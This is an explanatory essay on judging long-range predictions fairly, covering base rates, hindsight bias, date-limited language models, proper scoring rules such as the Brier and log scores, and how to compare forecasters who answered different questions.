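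For older predictions, the grader has to rely on surveys, official projections and the trade press. A sample of what specialists were writing is better evidence than a quotation from a famous sceptic. Wright quoted the Astronomer Royal who called space travel "utter bilge", but people remember that remark because events refuted it, and they have forgotten most of the sceptics who were right. The sample should predate the prediction, in case the forecaster had already persuaded the specialists.

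### How the deadline changes the baseline

Any of these baselines has to match the claim's horizon. If an event has the same chance *p* of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

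| Chance in any one year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |

In a forecast written in 2000, "by 2030" is a much easier claim than "in 2030". If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, the baseline is 45% for the whole period and 2% for 2030 alone. The baseline for the event happening for the *first* time in 2030 is only about 1%, because it must also not happen in the previous 29 years.

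Mistakes about a prediction's dates therefore cause mistakes in estimating its difficulty. Arb gave Clarke's prediction about Mars robots a horizon of 34 years, when Clarke had probably allowed 17. If the event has a 2% chance of happening each year, the longer horizon raises its baseline probability from 29% to 50%.

People are bad at converting a yearly probability into one for a longer period. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4% over a century. Some people add the yearly risks and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%. Tetlock's own forecasters raised their estimates as the horizon lengthened, but usually by less than the formula requires. A grader who asks for a 30-year probability should therefore also ask for a yearly or five-year one and check that the two are consistent.

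The formula assumes a steady yearly chance, so it can fail when events cluster. The 12% base rate over 25 years corresponds to 0.5% a year, which would give 5% over ten years. The actual ten-year figure was 10%, partly because Pakistan's tests followed India's within weeks. New technologies usually break the assumption differently, because their yearly chance starts near zero and rises as the parts become available. A steady rate therefore makes predictions with early deadlines look easier than they were.

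### How added detail changes the baseline

Every detail that could turn out wrong makes a claim less likely. The 12% base rate shows how quickly this happens, if one treats 21 candidates as equally likely to go nuclear and independent of one another:

- At least one of them declares itself a nuclear power within 25 years: 93%.
- A particular one does so within 25 years: 12%.
- A particular one does so in a particular year: about 0.5%.

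A prediction that "the bomb will spread" is almost certain to come true, whereas one that names North Korea and 2006 is extremely difficult to get right. If readers later misremember the vague prediction as having named the country, the writer gets credit for the difficult one.

When a claim depends on several conditions, the grader multiplies their probabilities, estimating each one as if the earlier ones had come true. Tetlock and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 1997 who gives the North Korean regime a 20% chance of surviving for ten years and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The chance of both is 18%. A second forecaster with the two numbers swapped also gets 18%, but for different reasons. Writing out the steps makes it easier to see which part of a baseline is open to dispute. It also guards against the common error of thinking a detailed story more likely than a bare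 statement because it sounds better informed.

### Two predictions by Kurzweil

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that cochlear implants, which let deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve, would be in wide use by 2019. American regulators had approved a modern type for adults in 1985 and for children in 1990, and by the mid-1990s more than ten thousand people had one. If "wide use" means that hospitals in rich countries offer implants as a normal treatment, the prediction needed almost no change to come true. A reasonable baseline is 95% or higher, which gives a difficulty of at most 5 points.

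Kurzweil's prediction can also be read more strictly, to mean that most people who could benefit from an implant would have one. This was a bold claim in 1999, with a baseline probability of perhaps 10%, and it did not come true. The looser reading did come true, but it was an easy prediction.

The claim about life expectancy was much harder. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to the human lifespan every year, and that "we will be adding more than a year every year within ten years". Life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, and the longest-lived populations were gaining closer to 0.1. For the prediction to come true, the pace had to rise at least threefold in a decade and then stay there.

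Kurzweil was relying on acceleration, so it is fair to test his claim against his own trend. He put the gain in life expectancy at a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth century. Rising from that to half a year is a thirteenfold increase, which over a century means doubling about every 27 years. At that rate, the gain would have reached a full year per year in about 2028, not 2011. He later explained that he meant the years a person has left, rather than life expectancy at birth. That makes the prediction even harder to meet, since older people had been gaining less.

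A baseline of 1 or 2% therefore seems generous, and the prediction had a difficulty of at least 98 points. It failed, since American life expectancy hardly moved between 2010 and 2019. Simply counting correct predictions gives Kurzweil one out of two, but on the loose reading the correct one was worth at most 5 points.

### Judging difficulty afterwards

The most convenient method is to have someone read each old prediction and rate how hard it was, as Arb did on a five-level scale. But the rater usually knows what happened, so the ratings are open to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias in 1975 in three experiments on Israeli students, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

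In one of the experiments, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes, which had to total 100%. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups was also told that a different one of the outcomes had happened, so three of these groups had false information. Students who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those told the British had won. False outcomes also seemed more likely to students who were told they had happened. The average probability for a Gurkha victory was 21.3% among students who weren't told an outcome and 38.4% among those told the Gurkhas had won.

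In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people who were told an outcome rated it as more likely, by 10.8 points on average. Two further experiments, closer to what a grader does, also found this effect. The increase was 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and 8.7 points when he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know it. The second task is almost exactly what a grader does when estimating what an informed contemporary would have thought.

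Learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If a prediction had a true baseline of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, a rater who knows it came true may put the odds at 1 to 2, or 33%. Its difficulty then drops from 80 points to 67. The effect was larger for less likely outcomes, so the boldest correct predictions lose the most credit. Raters also judge failed predictions too harshly, because these look sillier afterwards than they did at the time.

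Attempts to replicate the experiments on hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect in the experiment where people try to ignore what they know. The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain, so graders should not correct for it by subtracting 10 points from every estimate.

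### Keeping the outcome out

Warning raters about hindsight bias does not solve the problem. According to *I knew it all along*, a later account of this research, Fischhoff found in 1977 that the bias persisted even when people knew about it and were told to avoid it. It is better to use raters who do not know the outcome. Fischhoff reports that in five other experiments, people gave an event the same probability whether it was set in the past or the future. A rater who does not know the outcome can therefore substitute for someone forecasting the event beforehand, at least if both have the same information.

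Blinding works for obscure claims, such as the range of a particular army radio, but not for famous ones, such as whether people live on Mars, because raters already know the outcome. For famous outcomes, the grader can restrict raters to documents from before the prediction and make them cite a page for each step of their estimate. A fixed rule should select the documents, for example every article on the subject in two named journals over the previous three years. Otherwise, a grader searching an archive would tend to pick out clues that seem relevant only in hindsight. In the Gurkha experiment, students rated the relevance of the fact that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, they gave it 4.28 if they did not know the outcome and 5.78 if they thought the British had won.

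A language model told to pretend that it is 1999 may still use what it knows about later events. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this kind of instruction with nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. Some questions had resolved before the models' training data ended, and the others afterwards. The models did much better on the ones whose answers they might have seen. Telling them to use only what was known before January 2023 closed 48% of that gap overall, with a range from 91% for business questions to 33% for politics.

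The later questions could have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither model's training data could have included, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem, because about 98% of it contained no reference to later events. As with Fischhoff's students, knowledge of the outcomes still affected the models' answers, even when their reasoning appeared to exclude it.

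### Models trained only on old text

A more promising approach is to train a model only on text written up to a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. They gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how improbable the wording was under the model. This improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar rise after the cut-off in TypewriterLM, a model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. A modern model showed little change over time.

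Graders need models with many different cut-offs, and these are starting to appear. Luo and colleagues mention a family called Ranke-4B, with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. Graders could use these on Heinlein's 1949 list. For recent predictions, *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces twelve small models with yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024.

A baseline taken straight from such a model can be wrong because later knowledge still gets into the training data, often through modern introductions to old books or wrongly dated files. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his legislation, and it had information about the division of Germany after the Second World War. Surprise is also an imperfect measure of probability, because an unfamiliar word can make a sentence surprising even if the event was likely. A grader could reduce this problem by comparing two sentences that differ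 only in the outcome, such as "people will have reached Mars by 2000" and "people will not have reached Mars by 2000".

The models are also weak. On an easy multiple-choice science test, TypewriterLM got 43% right and talkie 56%, while a modern model smaller than either got 77%. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its own dated models as a "conservative lower bound" on what was predictable. Similarly, if even a weak model with no later knowledge rates an event as likely, the prediction was probably easy, but a well-informed person might have seen the event coming even when the model does not rate it as likely.

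Graders don't need to do any of this reconstruction for predictions that people are making now. They can write down the resolution rule today, ask several informed people for a probability, save any market price, and keep these records until the deadline.

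## Scoring probabilities against a baseline

Suppose an event looked 5% likely when forecasters made their predictions, and it then happened. A forecaster who said 40% improved on that baseline a great deal and deserves more credit than one who said 6%, who barely improved on it. The grader needs a scoring rule to turn a probability and an outcome into points, but several rules that look sensible reward people for stating probabilities they do not believe.

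### The Brier score and the log score

The best-known rule is the squared error, which Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier complained that forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their score than to analyse the weather, and wanted a score that nobody could improve by "playing the system". The original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. Most people now count only one of them, which halves the score.

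The main alternative is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace back at least to 1952. If *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the two scores are:

- Brier score = (*p* − *x*)², where lower is better.
- Log score = log₂ *p* if the event happens and log₂(1 − *p*) if it does not, where higher is better.

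A forecast of 70% therefore has a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Its log scores, using base 2, are −0.51 and −1.74 bits. Many authors use natural logarithms instead, which changes only the unit. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

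Honesty is the best policy under either rule, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is *q* but reports *p*. The Brier score he or she expects is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not contain *p*, so the forecaster can do nothing about it. The squared term is smallest when *p* = *q*. For the log score, the forecaster expects

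*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

and the slope of this with respect to *p* is proportional to (*q* − *p*) / *p*(1 − *p*). The slope is positive while *p* is below *q* and negative once *p* is above it, so the expected score peaks at *p* = *q*. A rule with this property is a *proper scoring rule*.

A scoring rule can easily reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. If the grader uses the distance between the forecast and the outcome, without squaring it, someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects an error of 0.48 by saying 60%, but only 0.40 by saying 100%. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that this linear score pushes forecasters to 0 or 100% whenever they think one outcome is more likely than the other.

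A proper score encourages honesty only if the forecaster's reward is proportional to the score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a football prediction tournament in the mathematics department at York, in which MacKay was ahead with a few games left. To protect the lead, MacKay stopped submitting the probabilities he had calculated and switched to more cautious ones, which turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers'. The head of department, in second place, had been copying the bookmakers all along. A forecaster who is behind has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate in the hope of catching up. Fame works much like a prize for first place, so pundits still have reasons to exaggerate under a proper score, although the score itself doesn't add one.

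### How easy questions improve a score

The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the expected Brier score of a forecaster who knows the true probability. It is 0.25 when an event has a 50% chance, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.02 at 2%. Differences in difficulty can therefore affect scores more than differences in skill. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, calculates that raising the true probability from 10% to 20% adds 0.07 to a perfect forecaster's expected score, while misjudging a probability by 10 points adds only 0.01. In Hoessly's simulations of medical predictions, perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.168 on one set of risks and 0.054 on another. Adding 10 points to every forecast in the second set raised its score only to 0.064, so bad forecasts on easy cases still scored far better than perfect forecasts on hard ones.

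In 1973 Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, found a way to separate these effects. The grader sorts the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability, and then splits the average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened.
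- Resolution is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and how often events happened overall. It is large when the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones.
- Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the overall share of events that happened.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter derivation than Murphy's own, using two extra sets of forecasts. To make the first set, the grader replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed in its group. To make the second, the grader replaces every forecast with the overall frequency. Calibration error is how much better the first set scores than the original forecasts, resolution is how much better the first set scores than the second, and uncertainty is the second set's score.

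Finley's tornado forecasts gave no probabilities, so the first column treats "tornado" as 100% and "no tornado" as 0%. The second column replaces these with 28% and 0.9%, which is how often tornadoes followed each forecast. The third gives every district a 1.8% chance.

| | Finley, as 100% or 0% | Finley, as 28% or 0.9% | 1.8% every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.0186 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |
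| Uncertainty | 0.0179 | 0.0179 | 0.0179 |
| Brier score (rounded) | 0.0339 | 0.0153 | 0.0179 |

Finley's resolution is the same in the first two columns because restating the forecasts does not change what he knew. His calibration error explains why he did worse than the constant forecast. The second column makes him look better than he was, since nobody knew the 28% in advance. All three scores look excellent beside the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%, because of the uncertainty term, which depends only on how rare tornadoes are. If two forecasters have the same calibration error and resolution, but events happen 50% of the time in one set of questions and 2% in the other, the second forecaster's score is 0.23 lower from the difference in uncertainty alone.

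Murphy's split isolates easiness when all the questions are of one kind, as Finley's were, but a futurist's book mixes many kinds. Suppose it contains 50 claims that are 98% likely and 50 that are 2% likely, and the author assigns those probabilities. About half the events happen, so the uncertainty term is 0.25, as if the questions were coin flips. The author gets a resolution of 0.23 for telling the obvious successes from the obvious failures, and a final score of 0.02. Hamill and Juras (2006) list the Brier skill score, which compares a forecaster with a single overall base rate, among measures that can misstate skill in this way. Giving each question its own baseline solves this problem.

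### Gain over the baseline

*Gain* is the forecaster's improvement on the baseline forecast for the same question. If *b* is the baseline probability, the two versions are:

- Brier gain = (*b* − *x*)² − (*p* − *x*)².
- Log gain = log₂(*p*/*b*) if the event happens, and log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*)) if it does not.

Higher is better in both, and a forecaster who repeats the baseline gets zero.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest, provided the grader fixes it in advance. Write *S*(*p*, *x*) for any proper score where higher is better. A forecaster who believes *q* expects a gain of

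[*q* *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) *S*(*p*, 0)] − [*q* *S*(*b*, 1) + (1 − *q*) *S*(*b*, 0)].

The second bracket does not contain *p*, so the report that maximizes the first bracket also maximizes the whole expression. For a proper score, that report is *q*. Waghmare and Ziegel state more generally that adding something that depends only on the outcome does not change the best forecast. The proof fails if the forecaster can influence the baseline, for example because it is the average forecast of a group that includes the forecaster.

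For the Brier score, the expected gain is (*b* − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)². The term *q*(1 − *q*), which favored easy questions, cancels out. An honest forecaster reports *p* = *q* and so expects a gain of (*b* − *q*)², the squared distance between their belief and the baseline. A forecaster who agrees with the baseline therefore expects a gain of zero.

The gains below are for an easy claim, with a baseline of 0.98 and a forecast of 0.99, and a bold claim, with a baseline of 0.05 and a forecast of 0.40.

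| | Easy claim | Bold claim |
|---|---|---|
| Log gain if true | +0.015 bits | +3 bits |
| Log gain if false | −1 bit | −0.66 bits |
| Brier gain if true | +0.0003 | +0.5425 |
| Brier gain if false | −0.0197 | −0.1575 |

The bold forecaster gave the event eight times the baseline's probability, which is three doublings, and each doubling adds one bit, so the gain is three bits. A forecaster would need about 205 correct easy claims to gain as much, or about 1,800 on the Brier version. The bold claim can be worth making even when it will probably turn out false. If 40% is the right probability, the forecaster expects to gain 0.80 bits, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

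MacKay explains that the log gain also measures how fast a gambler's money would grow against a bookmaker who offers odds at the baseline, if the gambler always stakes the fraction that maximizes long-run growth. A gambler who has $100 and gives the bold claim a 40% chance should stake about $37 at odds of 19 to 1, ending up with $800 if the claim comes true and $63 if it doesn't. On the easy claim, the gambler should stake $50 to win $1.02. Caplan's bet against Ron Paul was of this kind.

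Ranking forecasters by gain can therefore reverse their ranking by hit rate. Suppose one person makes 100 claims like the easy one, and all of them come true. Their total gain is 1.5 bits, and someone who knew only the baseline would have had a 13% chance of the same record. Another person assigns a 40% probability to each of ten independent events with baselines of 5%, and three happen. Their total gain is 4.4 bits. If the baselines were right, three or more of the events would happen only about 1% of the time.

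### Skill scores and hedging

Meteorologists usually divide instead of subtracting. Their *skill score* is

1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score),

which is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one who only matches the baseline. In Tetlock's study, the experts' skill score over 25 years, with the base rate as the baseline, was about 0.5 on nuclear proliferation (0.05 against 0.10) and about 0.12 on borders (0.15 against 0.17). These figures are easy to grasp, but they depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Siegert evaluated forecasts of European summer temperatures with a related score. By that measure they were 37% better than the long-run average but only 23% better than a forecast based on the previous summer.

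Division also creates a problem that subtraction avoids. *Hedging and Skill Scores* (Murphy, 1973) found that neither of two versions of the skill score was proper. In the first, the grader calculates a skill score for each forecast separately. For the bold claim, the baseline's Brier score is 0.9025 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers makes a squared error count 361 times as much when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the probability is 40% and reports it therefore scores 0.60 if the event happens and −63 if it doesn't. To get the best expected score, that forecaster should report about 0.2%, which is lower than the baseline.

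In the second version, the grader averages all the Brier scores before dividing. Murphy found that this usually encourages only modest hedging, which becomes negligible with about 100 forecasts or more. That is little help with long-range predictions, since few people have 100 that have come due.

The fix is to divide by a number that the outcomes cannot change. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that the skill score stays proper if the base rate comes from other data and the grader divides by the baseline's long-run expected score, *b*(1 − *b*). It is no longer proper if the grader takes the base rate from the sample being scored. Gneiting and Raftery corrected a 2004 paper that had called the usual Brier skill score proper. Subtracting the baseline's score is simpler. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses both methods, giving a ratio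 for the Brier score but comparing two models' log scores by subtraction.

Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, built the baseline into the scoring rule. Under the ordinary Brier and log scores, a well-calibrated forecaster expects the worst score when the probability is 50%. Winkler's asymmetric rules move that low point to the baseline, *b*. The quadratic version divides the Brier gain by (1 − *b*)² if the forecast is at or above the baseline, or by *b*² if it is below. Whether or not the event happens, repeating the baseline scores 0 and being certain and right scores 1. The rule is proper because the divisor changes only when the forecast crosses the baseline, and forecasters expect a negative score if they report a probability on the opposite side of the baseline from the one they believe.

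Winkler wanted scores that were more comparable between situations, and applied the quadratic rule to a large set of precipitation forecasts. The rule has a serious drawback for long-range predictions, because an easy claim can earn more than a bold one. The bold claim scores 0.60 if true and −0.17 if false, but the easy claim scores 0.75 if true and −49 if false. The rule divides the forecaster's gain over the baseline by the largest gain possible, which is very small when the baseline is 98%, so moving to 99% achieves a large share of it. A grader who wants harder predictions to earn more credit should use the undivided gain.

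### Which weights are safe

A grader may still want to give some questions more weight, perhaps because they matter more or because several others overlap. This is safe if the grader sets the weights before the outcomes are known and does not base them on the forecast. Tripling a question's score triples the expected score of every possible report, so the same report remains best. Weights for difficulty are safe under the same conditions, but they count difficulty twice because gain already rewards it. A bonus for moving away from the baseline is unsafe even if the grader announces it in advance, because it gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate.

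The tempting mistake is to give extra weight to surprising events after they happen. Suppose a question counts *w* times as much if the event happens as it does otherwise. Under either the Brier or the log score, the best report for someone who believes *q* is then

*wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*).

A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance should report 25% if the event counts triple, and 53% if it counts ten times as much. If the grader looks only at events that happened, the best report is always 100%.

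Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, credit a general version of this result to a 2011 paper by Gneiting and Ranjan, and show how badly such grading can mislead. They simulated 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve whose centre kept changing. One forecaster knew the centre each time, and a second knew only the long-run distribution. A third, the "extremist", also knew the centre but always added 2.5, which is two and a half times the standard deviation of the outcomes. These were their average squared errors:

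| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the centre | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Knows the long-run distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best when the grader looks only at extreme outcomes. The same reversal occurs when the three forecasters give full probability distributions and the grader uses log scores. The effect is weaker where events are highly predictable, but that is little help in grading forecasts for the next thirty years.

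Public opinion tends to work like the right-hand column. Lerch and colleagues mention the economists who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, and the six Italian scientists convicted of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009. An appeal later cleared the scientists, but a seismologist who remembers the trial has a strong reason to warn too often. The equivalent in long-range forecasting is to list the great surprises of the past fifty years and ask who predicted them. That list will favour people who predicted upheaval every year. A fair grader also has to count the collapses and breakthroughs they predicted that never came.

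*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that sorting results by outcome can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of 100 events, and ten happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who looks only at those ten will see a forecaster who thought each one unlikely. A grader can safely sort by forecast instead, for example by examining all the events given less than 20%, because that group includes the ones that did not happen.

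Lerch and colleagues also describe proper scores that give more weight to a chosen range of outcomes, such as very high inflation. These scores restore the correct ranking of the three simulated forecasters because they score the probability given to that range whether or not the outcome falls inside it. But in several of the simulations, the ordinary log score detected the better forecaster at least as well, so a grader with yes-or-no claims has little reason to use anything more elaborate.

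### Rare events and forecasts of zero

The Brier and log scores are both proper, but they can rank the same forecasters differently. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers used both scores to rank ten volunteers who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15. Five volunteers' ranks differed by at least four places, and one, who had made extreme forecasts that turned out wrong, was third by the Brier score and last by the log score. Ten people are too few to show how often this happens, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

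The Brier and log scores disagree mostly about probabilities near 0 and 100%. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for this error is 0.00008, the same as for saying 50.9% when the true chance is 50%. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the first error is about 87 times that for the second. That seems more appropriate for something like a nuclear war, where a tenfold error in a small risk could matter enormously. But the log score penalizes such underestimates only when the events happen. If 100 independent risks each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. A forecaster who said 0.1% for all of them would then score better under both rules than one who correctly said 1%.

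The extreme case is a forecast of zero for something that then happens. Its Brier score is 1, the worst possible for one question, but scores of 0.05 on twenty other questions would bring the average down to a respectable 0.095. Its log score is minus infinity, and no number of later successes can raise the average. MacKay defends this by comparing the forecaster to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. A forecast of zero means that the event is impossible, so the penalty is fair in principle.

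People often write zero when they mean "very unlikely", as Tetlock's forecasters had to when they could answer only in steps of 10%. If an event forecast at zero then happened, even an otherwise excellent expert would get an infinitely bad log score. The usual remedy is to set a floor on the probabilities used for scoring. Decision Science News reports that in a 1971 experiment, Winkler treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when working out the penalty. The floor should suit the forecasting scale, because it can greatly change the score. If an event with a baseline of 12% happens after a forecast of zero, a floor of 0.1% gives a loss of 6.9 bits relative to the baseline. The loss is only 2.3 bits with a floor of 2.5%, which is halfway between zero and 5%, the point where people would round up to 10%.

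The log gain also fails if the baseline is zero, as it is for any change when the baseline is "nothing will change". Anyone who gave the change even a 1% chance would receive infinite credit when it happened. Small errors in a low baseline cause nearly as much trouble. The experts' 71% forecast that Pakistan would declare itself a nuclear power has a log gain of 2.6 bits, or a Brier gain of 0.69, against the 12% base rate for Tetlock's candidates. Against the 1.5% base rate for all the world's states, the log gain would more than double, to 5.6 bits, while the Brier gain would rise by 28%, to 0.89.

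For old predictions, the Brier gain is therefore the better main score. The grader has usually had to reconstruct the baseline, the probabilities are coarse, and there are so few questions that one misplaced zero could dominate the log gain. The log gain is better for forecasts that people are recording now, if they are willing to distinguish 1% from 0.1% and a market price or a panel of informed people supplies the baseline. It is also better when a question has more than two possible answers, because the Brier score then depends on how the forecaster divides probability among the wrong answers, which cannot happen with yes-or-no claims. In one of MacKay's examples, a forecaster who gave the eventual winner of a match 55% gets a worse Brier score than one who gave it 50%, only because of how they divided the rest between a draw and a loss.

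Both scores are easy to calculate, and a grader can use both as long as they say which one will decide the ranking before looking up the outcomes. If the two scores rank forecasters differently, the cause is often one or two extreme forecasts. The grader should print those forecasts so readers can judge whether the forecaster was reckless or just rounded a probability.

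## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A grader who has scored several forecasters will want to rank them, but they have usually answered different questions. Suppose A and B answered two questions each and have only question 2 in common, while C answered all three. These are their Brier scores, where lower is better:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
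| A | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | 0.05 |
| B | – | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

A's average is less than a third of B's, but B did better on the one question they share. B's average is poor only because of question 3, where C did even worse. A beat C by 0.01 and 0.02, an average of 0.015, while B beat C by 0.04 and 0.10, an average of 0.07, so B is ahead when both are compared with C. Three questions are far too few to separate skill from luck, but the same reversal can happen with hundreds.

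Comparing people only on the questions they share is fair, but it wastes most of the data. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, point out that the shared set shrinks as more forecasters join. In their data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world politics, more than 4,300 people chose which of over 300 questions to answer, and almost 66% of the possible answers are missing. Bo and colleagues assume that people prefer questions that look easy or fall within their own field, which would make their average scores look too good.

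### Scores relative to other people

The simplest remedy is to take each forecaster's score on a question and subtract the average score of everyone who answered it. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) does this with Brier scores to compare AI systems that answered different questions. Good Judgment Open rewards both ordinary and relative Brier scores, according to a comment on *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions*.

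Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a logarithmic version called the *peer score*. The site takes the difference between a forecaster's log score and each other person's, averages the differences and multiplies by 100. Here are the peer scores for three people after an event happens, using natural logarithms:

| Probability given | Log score × 100 | Average of the other two | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
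| 80% | −22.3 | −85.7 | +63.4 |
| 60% | −51.1 | −71.4 | +20.3 |
| 30% | −120.4 | −36.7 | −83.7 |

A peer score is a log gain like those in the last section, except that other people's average score replaces the baseline's. The peer scores on a question always add up to zero. The score stays proper because a forecaster's own report doesn't count toward the average used to score it.

The crowd's median forecast is better than most individual forecasts, so anyone who copies it usually gets a positive peer score. To prevent copying, many Metaculus tournaments hide the median for the first part of the time a question is open. Relative scores also make forecasters compete for rank, and *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* notes that this gives them a reason to keep good evidence to themselves.

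Researchers on the Good Judgment Project often went a step further and divided by the spread of the scores. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, give the formula:

standardised score = (forecaster's Brier score − average on that question) / standard deviation on that question

Dividing by the standard deviation of the crowd's scores keeps a few questions with widely scattered scores from dominating the total, but it has the same problem Murphy found in skill scores, because the outcome changes the divisor. Suppose a large crowd is evenly split between forecasts of 2%, 5% and 8%. The standard deviation of its Brier scores is 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.047 if it does, so a squared error counts about 19 times as much when the event doesn't happen. Someone who believes the probability is 40% would get the best expected score by reporting about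 3%. Subtraction alone is therefore better for forecasters who disagree sharply with the crowd.

### One term per forecaster and one per question

A relative score depends on who else answered. If only excellent forecasters attempt question 3, an above-average person will look poor on it. A *two-way model* deals with this by estimating everybody's accuracy and every question's difficulty together:

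Brier score = forecaster's term + question's term + error

The grader chooses the terms that minimize the total squared error across all the answers. In the opening example, if C's term is set at zero, the question terms are 0.057, 0.090 and 0.383, A's term is −0.023 and B's is −0.067. A's lead over C is larger than the 0.015 from the direct comparison because the fit also uses an indirect comparison through B. A was only slightly worse than B on question 2, and B was far better than C on question 3.

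To return to the familiar scale, the grader subtracts each question's term from the score and adds back the average question term, which is 0.177:

| | Raw average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 | 0.153 |
| B | 0.170 | 0.110 |
| C | 0.177 | 0.177 |

ForecastBench, an ongoing public test of AI systems' forecasts, uses this adjustment. For questions generated from databases, such as those on share prices, it estimates the question terms across all the forecasting methods tested, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the code and found that for questions from prediction markets, the main leaderboard instead defines difficulty as the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts are due, so the market serves as C.

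The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, checked the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. According to Dominus, the adjusted Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. These results strongly support adjusting scores, although the ranking of the two adjusted methods may depend on how the simulated forecasters were designed to behave.

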